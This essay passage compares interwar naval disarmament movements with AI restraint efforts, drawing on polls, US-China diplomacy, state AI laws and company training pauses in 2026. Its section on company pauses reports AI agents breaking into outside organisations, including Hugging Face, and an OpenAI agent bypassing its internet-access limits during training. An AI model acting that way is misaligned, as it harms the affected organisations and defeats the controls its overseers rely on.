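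### Ozaki's campaign in Japan

In December 1920 Senator Borah proposed halving naval construction. An opponent could reply that the Japanese would never agree, but in February 1921 Ozaki Yukio, a veteran member of the Diet, Japan's parliament, introduced a resolution much like Borah's, calling for an agreement with Britain and the United States to limit naval armaments. It lost by 285 votes to 38, so Ozaki took his case to the public in a long speaking tour.

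Ozaki reportedly also gave out postcards asking for people's opinions, and the great majority of those who replied wanted limits. The replies should not be read as an opinion poll, because people who came to hear Ozaki were already more likely to agree with him, and those who disagreed had less reason to send the card back. The campaign at least gave people outside Japan evidence that disarmament had some support there.

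Fanning thinks that Ozaki's work in the press and the Diet persuaded more politicians to call for talks, but that the prime minister, Hara Kei, also had his own reasons to want them. Diplomacy alone had not calmed American worries about Japan's building programme, and Hara did not want Britain and the United States to meet without him. He also hoped that a naval agreement would bring his cabinet closer to the admirals and reduce the army's power to interfere in foreign policy. Fanning also says that Japanese public opinion in the 1920s favoured a strong navy, although the government had to limit spending. Ozaki had probably found real but limited public support, which became useful when the government's interests moved towards an agreement.

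The argument from fear of a rival was wrong about Japan in 1921. The Japanese government came to Washington, signed the treaty and scrapped ships. It could do so partly because Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, supported the agreement. Under the Japanese constitution, the military could appeal directly to the emperor, bypassing the prime minister and the Diet. Voters and civilian ministers therefore depended on the goodwill of senior officers in a way that their British and American counterparts did not.

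That weakness became serious after the London conference. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi had strong public backing, since his party won a large majority in February 1930 while the delegates were negotiating. He accepted the treaty against the advice of the chief of the naval staff, Katō Kanji. His opponents, including the main opposition party, accused him of usurping the emperor's command of the armed forces. He secured ratification in October. The following month a young nationalist shot him at Tokyo station, and he died of the wound in 1931.

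In September 1931 Japanese army officers staged a railway explosion in Manchuria and used it as an excuse to seize the region, without the cabinet's approval. In May 1932 a group of young naval officers, angry about the London treaty among other things, murdered Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi. Inukai had attacked Hamaguchi over the treaty when he was leader of the opposition. No party leader headed a Japanese government again until after the Second World War. A large part of the public pressure in Japan now favoured the men who had killed an elected politician, and more than 100,000 people petitioned for leniency when the officers stood trial.

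By the time Japan renounced the naval treaty in 1934, the rival argument had become correct about Japan. Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, partly blame American weakness for this. The Depression had turned Americans inward, and Japan's naval leaders concluded that the United States would lack the will to use its much greater industrial strength. President Franklin Roosevelt at first tried to bring Japan back to negotiations through restraint, which only strengthened that view.

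This is a reasonable warning against holding back alone and hoping that a determined rival will follow, but it is less convincing as a case for building more. By the same account, when Roosevelt finally ordered an enormous fleet, Japan's leaders became no more willing to negotiate, and they attacked while they still had a head start. Once the officers were in control, neither American restraint nor American construction made them accept limits. The earlier loss of civilian control was the main reason naval limitation failed.

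Peace movements in different countries could also unintentionally weaken one another. In *The Possibilities of Transnational Activism*, a history of the interwar disarmament campaign, Thomas Davies finds that the publics of different countries held incompatible views of disarmament. At the World Disarmament Conference of 1932, many French people wanted guarantees against a German attack before France reduced its arms, while many Germans wanted the same right to arms as other countries. A British campaigner who demanded large reductions without a new promise to defend France could seem to the French to be adding to the danger. Because all their petitions used the word "disarmament", it was easy to overestimate how much the movements agreed.

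### What people in the United States, Europe and China think of AI

A similar misunderstanding is possible with AI, because public attitudes toward it differ between countries. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, reported in Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, 83 per cent of respondents in China said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States and 36 per cent in the Netherlands. Opinion elsewhere in Europe was generally closer to the American figure than to the Chinese one, though it had become more favourable in Britain, France and Germany since 2022.

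In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned than excited, the highest shares in the survey, compared with a median of 34 per cent. Pew did not include China. Both surveys predate the break-ins of 2026, so they are better evidence of long-standing differences between countries than of opinion today.

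Ipsos asked about AI products, so its results may not show whether a campaigner would find more support for restraint in San Francisco or Rome than in Shanghai. A person in Shanghai may find a translation app helpful and still want the government to forbid a system that nobody can control, and someone in the Netherlands who dislikes chatbots may have no opinion on superintelligence. It would be more useful to ask people in all three cities whether they would accept a halt if the other countries halted as well.

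Chinese polls also need more caution than Western ones. Ipsos warns that its online sample in China is more urban, educated and affluent than the general population, and such people are probably readier to use AI. Respondents may also avoid sounding critical of something their government promotes. The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested this for opinions of the Communist Party by comparing direct questions with a method that hides each person's answer. Support for the party was more than 20 points lower when answers were hidden. AI is a less dangerous subject, so the distortion is likely to be smaller, and researchers can't correct AI polls by subtracting the same 20 points.

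Chinese people have few independent ways to press their views on AI. A campaign group needs official approval to register, and marchers need a police permit that a critical group is very unlikely to get. Editors work under censorship. It is hard to imagine a Chinese version of PauseAI openly recruiting members and rallying outside laboratories under these rules.

Narrower forms of advocacy are possible in China. Scientists can warn about AI at conferences, in official advisory bodies and in joint statements with foreign colleagues. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence, as did Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu. People can also complain about local harms. In 2024 a taxi company in Wuhan petitioned the authorities about Baidu's driverless cars, which it said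 were taking its drivers' livelihoods. The authorities can respond to such complaints without letting anyone organise against national policy. Ozaki had much more freedom, since he could put a motion to parliament, lose badly and then tour the country attacking the government's naval programme.

Maurer and Maurer, writing about nuclear weapons, see this as a decisive difference between 1921 and today. They argue that a broadly liberal outlook put pressure on the American, British and Japanese governments to negotiate, while China has neither a free press nor a public opinion strong enough to hold back its nuclear programme. This is a strong objection to any plan that depends on matching movements in the United States and China. An agreement is still possible, because governments can want one for their own reasons. The Soviet Union had no free press for most of the Cold War and still signed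 several arms treaties.

China's lack of a free public matters more after a treaty is signed. If an American company secretly broke the treaty, an employee could tell a journalist, and voters could punish officials who had looked away. An employee who did the same in China would face much greater danger and might find nobody able to publish the story. Foreign inspectors would have to make up for that. A Chinese official might reply that free elections create their own risk, since American voters can elect a president who abandons a treaty the last one signed.

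### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

The two governments have talked about AI several times in 2026, and their leaders' public positions are the opposite of what the American version of the rival argument would suggest. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs at the White House in September. They took the same positions at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told the leaders there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) quotes him as calling AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management.

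Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly warned that international rules could hold the United States back in its race with China. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued more specifically that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which attackers were already using.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour that day. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said in one sentence both that humans would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second version is much narrower, because a single drone strike might not count as major.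 It would still extend the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The public has only Bessent's word for the agreement so far. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry said that Xi called for coordination on safety and Trump called for cooperation, but it mentioned no specific mechanism. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* adds that since September the two sides have agreed in principle to explore a way to notify each other about serious AI incidents. Nobody has yet explained which incidents this would cover. Neither step would limit the training of more capable models, and neither president announced anything like the superintelligence treaty that demonstrators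 had asked for five days earlier.

On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that Washington wants both countries to slow down when it is working so hard to slow China.

Americans have reasons to doubt Xi too. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in China's state-run Global Times, reports that he wants AI always to remain "under human control". A government can say that and still build as fast as it can, and Xi has not publicly offered to stop anything. He also has an interest in limits, because any agreement that slows the leader gives the side that is behind more time, and Bessent believes that China's chip industry is many years behind.

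The powers that expected to lose the naval race also wanted limits in 1921. Maurer and Maurer quote Austen Chamberlain, then Britain's finance minister, as having little doubt that the United States would "outstrip us in the race". Katō Tomosaburō was certain that Japan could not keep up. Self-interest made both countries willing to sign, but their commitments still had value. The treaty needed an offer from the strongest builder, the United States, and Hughes made one so definite that Britain and Japan had to accept or refuse it in public.

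Trump has made no comparable offer, so the claim that China would refuse to slow down remains untested. He could test it by proposing a specific limit that would take effect only if China accepted the same limit and allowed inspectors to verify compliance. The United States would give up nothing if Xi refused. In 1921, Lodge wrongly expected Britain and Japan to refuse.

Maurer and Maurer would add that a rival bargains only when it fears what will happen otherwise. Harding privately promised a naval race if the talks failed, and they think the prospect of American building persuaded the other powers to agree. American chips and leading laboratories now give the United States that kind of leverage over China. But Harding also needed a deal, because he could not count on Congress to keep paying for battleships. Private investors are paying for AI, so Trump has no similar worry to push him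 to make an offer.

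## Did public pressure produce restraint?

Public opinion could have influenced the Washington treaty through Congress. Harding doubted that Congress would keep funding new warships, and voters' dislike of the cost was part of the reason it might not. But the governments also had their own reasons to stop building, so we cannot tell from the treaty alone which causes mattered. The conferences that failed are a better test of public pressure, because campaigners pressed for agreement at those too.

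### Pressure and results at four conferences

The largest campaign came before the World Disarmament Conference of 1932. Davies (2008), in *Transnational Campaigning for Disarmament*, counts over 4,000 demonstrations in Britain in the year before the conference opened. Women's organisations collected more than 12 million signatures for a petition, over two million of them in Britain but only half a million in France. Estimates of the participating organisations' combined membership range from 200 million to a billion. The upper figure is about half the world's population at the time, so it must count many people several times.

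If pressure were enough to produce a treaty, this conference should have done best, but it produced none.

| Conference | Public pressure | Need to save money | Agreement on strategic terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1921–22 | Strong in the United States, weak in Britain, limited in Japan | Severe in Japan, considerable in Britain, moderate in the United States | Reached during the talks, with a bargain over Pacific bases | Limits on capital ships and aircraft carriers |
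| Geneva, 1927 | Moderate, and stronger after the failure | Moderate | None on cruisers | No treaty |
| London, 1930 | Strong in Britain and the United States | Moderate, and rising as the Depression began | Britain and the United States settled the outline beforehand | Limits on the smaller warships of three powers |
| Geneva, 1932–34 | Strongest of the four, but with different demands in each country | Severe | None that satisfied both France and Germany | No treaty |

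*Approximate ratings, based mainly on the accounts of Fanning and Davies.*

Governments in 1932 had strong financial reasons to disarm, and Davies notes that their treasuries saw lower military spending as a way to cope with the Depression. But according to Fanning, the Depression also worked against disarmament, because British politicians and voters came to value shipyards for the jobs they provided. He thinks Americans largely stopped thinking about disarmament after 1930. That is hard to reconcile with the record numbers of signatures on the petitions Davies describes, unless organisers were working harder while most people worried about their wages and disarmament mattered less even to those who signed.

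The delegates had no terms that France and Germany could both accept. Historians traditionally blamed France for this. *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34* (Davies, 2004) reports that later scholars found British and American policy just as obstructive, and it goes further than they did in defending France.

Of the factors in the table, agreement on terms best matches the outcomes, but it explains less than it seems to, because governments that agree on terms have nearly finished the treaty. A more useful question is why they could agree in one year and not in another. The conferences of 1927 and 1930 allow a fairly clean comparison, since the same three governments had the same dispute over cruisers at both.

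By 1930 Britain and the United States were led by men who wanted a treaty more than their predecessors did. Herbert Hoover took office in March 1929 and Ramsay MacDonald in June, and their governments worked out much of the compromise before the conference met. Fanning reports that Hoover overrode his navy's General Board and accepted fewer cruisers with 8-inch guns. In practice he also accepted a 10:7 ratio with Japan in smaller ships, because he saw Hamaguchi's government as a force for peace. MacDonald visited Hoover in early October 1929, a few weeks before the Wall Street crash, so the Depression cannot have brought them together.

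Campaigners were more active in 1930 than in 1927, partly because the failure at Geneva had alarmed them, and they may have encouraged Hoover and MacDonald. But Fanning treats the two men's elections as opportunities for the peace groups, and does not claim that the groups brought them about. Few Americans are likely to have chosen Hoover in 1928 because of cruisers. The comparison suggests that pressure can help leaders who already want an agreement, but gives little evidence that it can make reluctant leaders want one.

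### Why Harding called a conference that Wilson had refused

Public pressure was therefore not sufficient for a treaty, but it might still have been necessary. The best evidence on whether it was necessary is the difference between Harding and his predecessor, Woodrow Wilson. Wilson refused to consider a naval conference in 1919 and 1920. Arms reduction was one of his own peace aims, but Fanning explains that he wanted a strong American navy to support the League of Nations.

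Memory of the war cannot explain the timing, because the war was even fresher in people's minds under Wilson. Several things changed before Harding sent his invitations. The Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, which kept the United States out of the League and removed Wilson's reason for a large fleet. A sharp recession made taxes harder to bear. Britain's alliance with Japan neared renewal. Borah began his campaign in Congress, with support from women's groups.

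A bombing test in July 1921 may have made scrapping battleships easier to accept, but it came too late to explain why the conference was called. Bombers under the American airman Billy Mitchell sank a captured German battleship on 21 July, and some contemporaries argued that ships so vulnerable were easier to give up. But on 8 July the State Department had already sounded out the other governments about a conference.

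Some kind of conference would probably have met without Borah. Early that July the British government was pressing Washington for talks on the Pacific, and many British ministers wanted a way out of the Japanese alliance. Harding seems to have meant to hold a meeting anyway, in his own time. The campaign more plausibly changed the size of the American offer. To settle only the alliance question, Harding could have proposed a pact on the Pacific islands and a modest cut in future building. Hughes instead offered to accept a much smaller fleet than his naval experts wanted. Fanning thinks Hughes knew that the American public would not approve large spending on arms.

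The Washington naval treaty did not need a strong public movement in every country that signed it. Fanning finds no strong public desire for disarmament in Britain in 1921, because the peace groups there were more interested in the League of Nations. Lloyd George was not keen either, and a majority of his cabinet had to override him before Britain would talk to the United States. Britain still agreed to scrap more than half a million tons of ships. Public pressure may have been necessary in the United States, which had the most to give up.

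### What historians think moved the governments

Fanning concludes that the peace groups influenced public opinion but mattered less than the public's memory of the war and the desire to save money. This judgment applies to the organisations, not to the public as a whole, because voters' memory of the war was also part of public opinion. A senator might fear voters who hated war even if none of them belonged to a peace society.

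The groups' success depended on the country. American campaigners had the most influence, because Congress debated policy in public and its weak parties left members open to persuasion. British campaigners could reach politicians just as easily, but strong parties controlled the government. Japanese groups had the least freedom to act. One of the two largest, the League of Nations Association of Japan, received 100,000 yen from the Foreign Ministry in 1924–25, which is unlikely to have made it more willing to challenge the government. Even the Americans won only partial victories. Their coalitions kept shifting, and leaders adopted their language while weakening their demands. Fanning also faults them for arguing in general terms and seldom pressing a government to change a particular technical position.

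In *Power in the Pacific* (1976), on which Fanning draws heavily, the historian Roger Dingman puts more weight on what each leader stood to gain politically at home. Harding held off Borah, united the Republican party behind him and could turn to tax reform. Lloyd George kept his coalition together and cut spending. Hara Kei, the Japanese prime minister, hoped for more control over the military, but an assassin killed him eight days before the conference opened.

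Dingman's account explains the timing well, as well as why admirals in all three countries lost the argument. It is largely compatible with an explanation from public opinion, because a treaty could strengthen Harding only if it pleased people whose support he needed. Leaders' ambitions and public feeling probably worked together in 1921, at least in the United States.

Leaders also tried to shape public opinion directly. Elihu Root, one of the American delegates, suggested a group to monitor and influence opinion during the conference, and Harding appointed an American Advisory Committee of prominent citizens. It included four women but hardly any members of peace groups. Fanning thinks it did what Hughes wanted by deflecting criticism from him and keeping the peace groups from interfering. According to Davies, the committee received 14 million pieces of mail during the conference, or about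 one for every eight Americans. Many were presumably printed cards and petitions. The volume of mail is much better evidence of public feeling than of public influence, because the government had set up the committee partly to absorb it.

British ministers discussed public opinion more candidly in private. *Britain's Policy-Making Elite, the Naval Disarmament Puzzle, and Public Opinion, 1927–1932* (1994) quotes the minutes of a defence committee from April 1927, when governments were preparing for the general disarmament conference. Lord Salisbury, a senior minister, said there were very good reasons to refuse a principle under discussion, but that refusing "might be impolitic" because of public opinion, particularly in England. His reluctance to refuse despite those reasons is evidence that public pressure matters. But the discussion concerned Britain's position in preparatory talks and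 did not commit anyone to scrapping ships.

The same article argues that British leaders never shared the public's belief that armaments themselves cause wars. They worried more about oil, war debts, tariffs and the right to blockade an enemy, and they used naval talks to win goodwill on these questions. If that is right, campaigners and ministers could want the same treaty for different reasons, and ministers would support limitation only as long as it helped them elsewhere.

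### Two ways to measure influence

Davies studied the campaign of the early 1930s and came to a sceptical conclusion. According to a review of his book in Connections, he credits activists with influencing a decision when senior policymakers cited them as a reason for it in their official or private correspondence. By this test the campaign had effects. Thousands of impatient letters to the president of the League's preparatory commission helped move the stalled commission towards a conference. Once the conference met, the great powers produced one ambitious plan after another.

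In February 1932 France proposed an international police force and reserving the heaviest weapons for the League. In June Hoover proposed to abolish "offensive" weapons such as tanks and bombers and to cut other forces by a third. MacDonald presented a similar British plan in March 1933. A Foreign Office official wrote that governments put such plans forward to avoid "being held responsible by world opinion for the breakdown" of the conference. None of the plans conceded enough for other governments to accept. In Davies's view, the campaign had changed how governments presented their policies much more than what they would give up.

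He holds the campaigners partly responsible. They all asked for a disarmament convention, but in each country they described one that would require little change from their own government. Voters came to expect a treaty on terms that other countries would never accept. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, wished there had been "more public education as to the methods of disarmament" and less eloquence about the ideal. Simon had an interest in blaming the public, since his own government was refusing what France wanted. Still, if the campaign had taught British voters about French fears, he might have found it easier to offer France a concession.

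Lynch reaches a much more favourable verdict in *Beyond Appeasement* because she examines the norms that the peace movements promoted, meaning shared standards for judging what a state may do. Connections contrasts this interest in "normative meaning" with Davies's attempt to measure the effect on policy. Lynch argues that the movements helped to create the standards on which governments founded the United Nations in 1945. A movement that failed to change policy in the 1930s could therefore still have influenced the next decade.

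By Davies's test, the Foreign Office official's remark shows that Britain was managing its reputation. By Lynch's, it also shows that a great power now felt obliged to justify keeping its weapons. British ministers had felt little such obligation in 1909, when the public was demanding eight battleships. Both readings are fair, and a change in how governments present their policies may be the first visible sign of a change in norms.

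Lynch's kind of influence is harder to disprove. Peace campaigners had wanted all states to take part equally in decisions about peace. The United Nations gives every member a vote in the General Assembly, but gives five powers a permanent veto over Security Council decisions. Another world war had also intervened, and it would have taught governments something about collective security even without the campaigns. *Internationalism in a Divided World* observes that historians increasingly credit the movements with creating a climate of opinion that made the United Nations possible, and calls for a more balanced view. Lynch is probably right that the movements left more behind than their defeats suggest. But people who think a danger is a few years away need the kind of influence that Davies looked for and found little of.

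### Whether the movements helped the aggressors

Some critics believe the peace movements had a large and disastrous effect. In their view, pressure for disarmament continued after Hitler came to power, delayed rearmament in Britain, France and the United States, and left those countries weaker when war came. Davies quotes Churchill's claim that the campaign made the liberal countries "an easy prey".

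The best-known evidence comes from East Fulham in London, where the Conservatives lost a safe seat in October 1933 to a Labour candidate who campaigned on disarmament, though housing and unemployment also mattered. The New York Review of Books says the result frightened Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader, more than Hitler's rise did, and that he rejected anything beyond a token increase in arms. In November 1936, as prime minister, Baldwin told Parliament that he would certainly have lost an election on rearmament in 1933 or 1934. He had a motive for blaming the voters, because it excused his own delay, but prime ministers rarely admit so openly that fear of the voters held them back.

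Fanning makes a similar charge about the navies. He writes that as Japan began to exceed the treaty limits in the later 1930s, public opinion in Britain and the United States made it impossible to outbuild the Japanese. He partly blames the peace movement, along with tight budgets and wishful thinking. However, Roosevelt's later naval buildup did not bring Japan's officers back to negotiations, so an earlier start might have won battles without preventing the war.

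Lynch replies that the usual story depends on a crude picture of the movements. Realist writers, who explain international politics mainly through states' power and interests, describe the British movement as largely pacifist and the American one as largely isolationist. They blame both for appeasement, the policy of meeting Hitler's demands to avoid war. Lynch finds serious contradictions in that account. The Peace Ballot results support her on Britain, since most respondents accepted military force against an aggressor. The League of Nations Union wanted governments to resist aggression together, which is close to the opposite of appeasement.

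*When States Appease* (2015) offers another explanation for British policy. It argues that Neville Chamberlain, prime minister from 1937, had strong partisan and electoral reasons to spend money at home, and that appeasement let him reduce the danger from Germany without giving up that spending. Voters matter in this explanation too, but because they wanted services and low taxes.

The charge seems strongest for 1933 to 1935, when Baldwin feared an election on rearmament, and weaker for Chamberlain's later agreements with Hitler. It also makes the movements harder to celebrate. Baldwin's admission is better evidence that public pressure restrained a government than anything Harding is known to have said, but in Baldwin's case the pressure held back Britain's defences while Germany was arming.

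### What came before the AI measures of 2026

The same test applies to AI. In 2026 American states had new measures, including California's SB 813 and AB 1405, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act. Six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and some companies paused part of their work. Polls had shown majorities in favor of caution since 2023, before any of these steps, so they cannot explain the timing of any one of them.

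The break-ins of 2026 also cannot have prompted the Californian bills, because legislators introduced both in early 2025, more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face. The original SB 813 would have let approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors, and neither proposal would have stopped anyone from training a model.

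New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, also before the break-ins and any large march against AI in the United States. Technology trade groups opposed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to an existing California law and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. She signed it days after Trump signed an order intended to discourage state AI laws, which suggests she saw some political value in having one. The law takes effect in January 2027. Public support may have helped it pass, but the industry still had considerable influence over its contents.

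In 2024 California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety precautions for the largest models and made developers liable for some disasters. Polls found majorities in favour, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law, endorsed by Anthropic, that centred on published safety plans and incident reports. Public support was broad in both years, but the demands on the companies had changed, as had some of the companies' positions. Two bills are not much evidence, but they suggest that a governor took less political risk by disappointing the public on AI than by disappointing the industry.

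To show that public pressure produced a state law such as Illinois's SB 315, a researcher would look for a legislator or governor who wanted to reject it but did not dare. Letters from constituents and private notes on how members decided to vote would be good evidence. A poll taken before the vote is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the public and the legislature agreed.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 followed the summer's break-ins and came less than three weeks after Amodei's essay on pacing. Trump had dismissed the idea of AI guardrails earlier that month. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that he and the heads of six companies had signed the accord. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but cannot be enforced in court. Trump promised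 the same day never to "stifle" AI.

With congressional elections five weeks away, Trump probably wanted to show voters that he was doing something. That would fit Davies's finding that governments under pressure in 1932 offered plans that required them to give up little. Every company covered by the accord also consented to it, and several had already called for some kind of slowdown. The accord is therefore weak evidence that the public can win concessions the industry does not want to make.

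### Company pauses and the incidents behind them

The company pauses came closest to what AI campaigners ask for, because some training stopped. On 11 July 2026 about 350 people marched in San Francisco to demand that AI companies commit to a pause. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. The timing alone does not show that the march caused the pause.

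But the attack on Hugging Face had begun on the day of the march, and OpenAI paused training to strengthen its controls after tracing the attack to its own agents. It would very likely have paused even if nobody had marched. The marchers had also asked each company to promise to stop if all the others did, whereas OpenAI paused alone and resumed after a short time.

The later pauses followed the same pattern. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. A month later it announced, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent bypassed the limits on its internet access during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet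 curbs* (2026). OpenAI then paused most work in which its most capable models use tools, and by the end of the month it had shelved the release of its next model.

Public opinion may have had an indirect effect. A company that expects voters, customers and senators to be angry about a second break-in has more reason to stop after the first. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so bad publicity could cost it money. How much this mattered is unknown. Davies could read what ministers had written to one another because governments eventually open their archives. Companies don't have to open theirs, though a lawsuit or a congressional inquiry might make their messages public sooner.

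In each case the company chose what to stop and when, and it will choose when to start again. The incidents seem to have produced more actual restraint in three months than campaigning did in three years, but the public doesn't control any of it.

### Protests against other technologies

Campaigners against AI also have precedents more recent than the interwar naval disarmament movements. A researcher who had taken part in AI protests looked at cases in which a government, company or university had held back a technology, and estimated how many percentage points protest had added to the chance of that outcome. An estimate of 30 points would mean, for example, that protest raised the chance from 20 per cent to 50.

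| What was held back | Points added by protest | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| British emissions, through specific cuts adopted from 2019 | 40–70 | Established scientific and political support |
| Harvard's test flight for research into dimming sunlight, 2021 | 30–60 | A small university project |
| New genetically modified crops in Europe, late 1990s | 30–50 | Mad cow disease; Green parties in government |
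| Nuclear arms, through Reagan's change of policy in the 1980s | 20–40 | Fear of war with the Soviet Union |
| Nuclear power in Germany, from 2011 | 10–30 | The Fukushima accident in Japan |
| CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, through national bans in the late 1970s | 5–25 | New scientific evidence |
| Kazakhstan's nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 | American diplomacy and money |
| Sweden's nuclear weapons programme, 1960s | 1–15 | High cost and doubtful military value |
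| CFCs, through stricter international rules from 1990 | 1–10 | The ozone hole; profitable substitutes |

These figures are informed guesses. The researcher spent only two to five hours on most of the cases and warned that important factors might be missing. A bigger problem is that all the cases ended in some restraint, so they cannot be used to estimate how often protest fails. A list of technologies that people protested against in vain would probably be much longer. Even the narrower ranges are wide because nobody can observe what would have happened without the protests.

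The order of the estimates is still informative. Protest gets more credit where one institution could cancel a project or one government could change its own policy, and less where several governments had to agree. Harvard's project was easy to pause because the university had little money at stake and no competitor waiting to go first. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, objected to the flight in an open letter, and about a month later the project's advisory committee put it on hold. Protest against Reagan's policy gets 20 to 40 points for changing his position but only 5 to 15 for the treaties that followed. A treaty on superintelligence would also require several governments to agree, so the lower range is the closer comparison.

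The European campaign against genetically modified crops, which the researcher studied for 70 to 80 hours, is harder for sceptics to dismiss because it defeated a profitable industry. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to the crops rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. The protests were mostly small, but they drew heavy press coverage, and the industry's advertising failed to win the public back. Nobody had died from eating the crops, but mad cow disease, which was unrelated, had made people distrust official assurances about food. This suggests that a movement may not need a disaster caused by the technology it opposes.

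Campaigners against genetically modified crops could also pressure supermarkets. Shoppers gained almost nothing from modified ingredients, and a supermarket that removed them lost very little, so the large chains gave way within about a year. By 1999 European governments had in effect stopped approving new crops. By contrast, many people who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast use it every week and would notice if it disappeared. A pause on training new models would be easier for them to accept than a ban, because they would keep the products they already have. But customers could not boycott the model that campaigners want to prevent, because it is not yet on sale.
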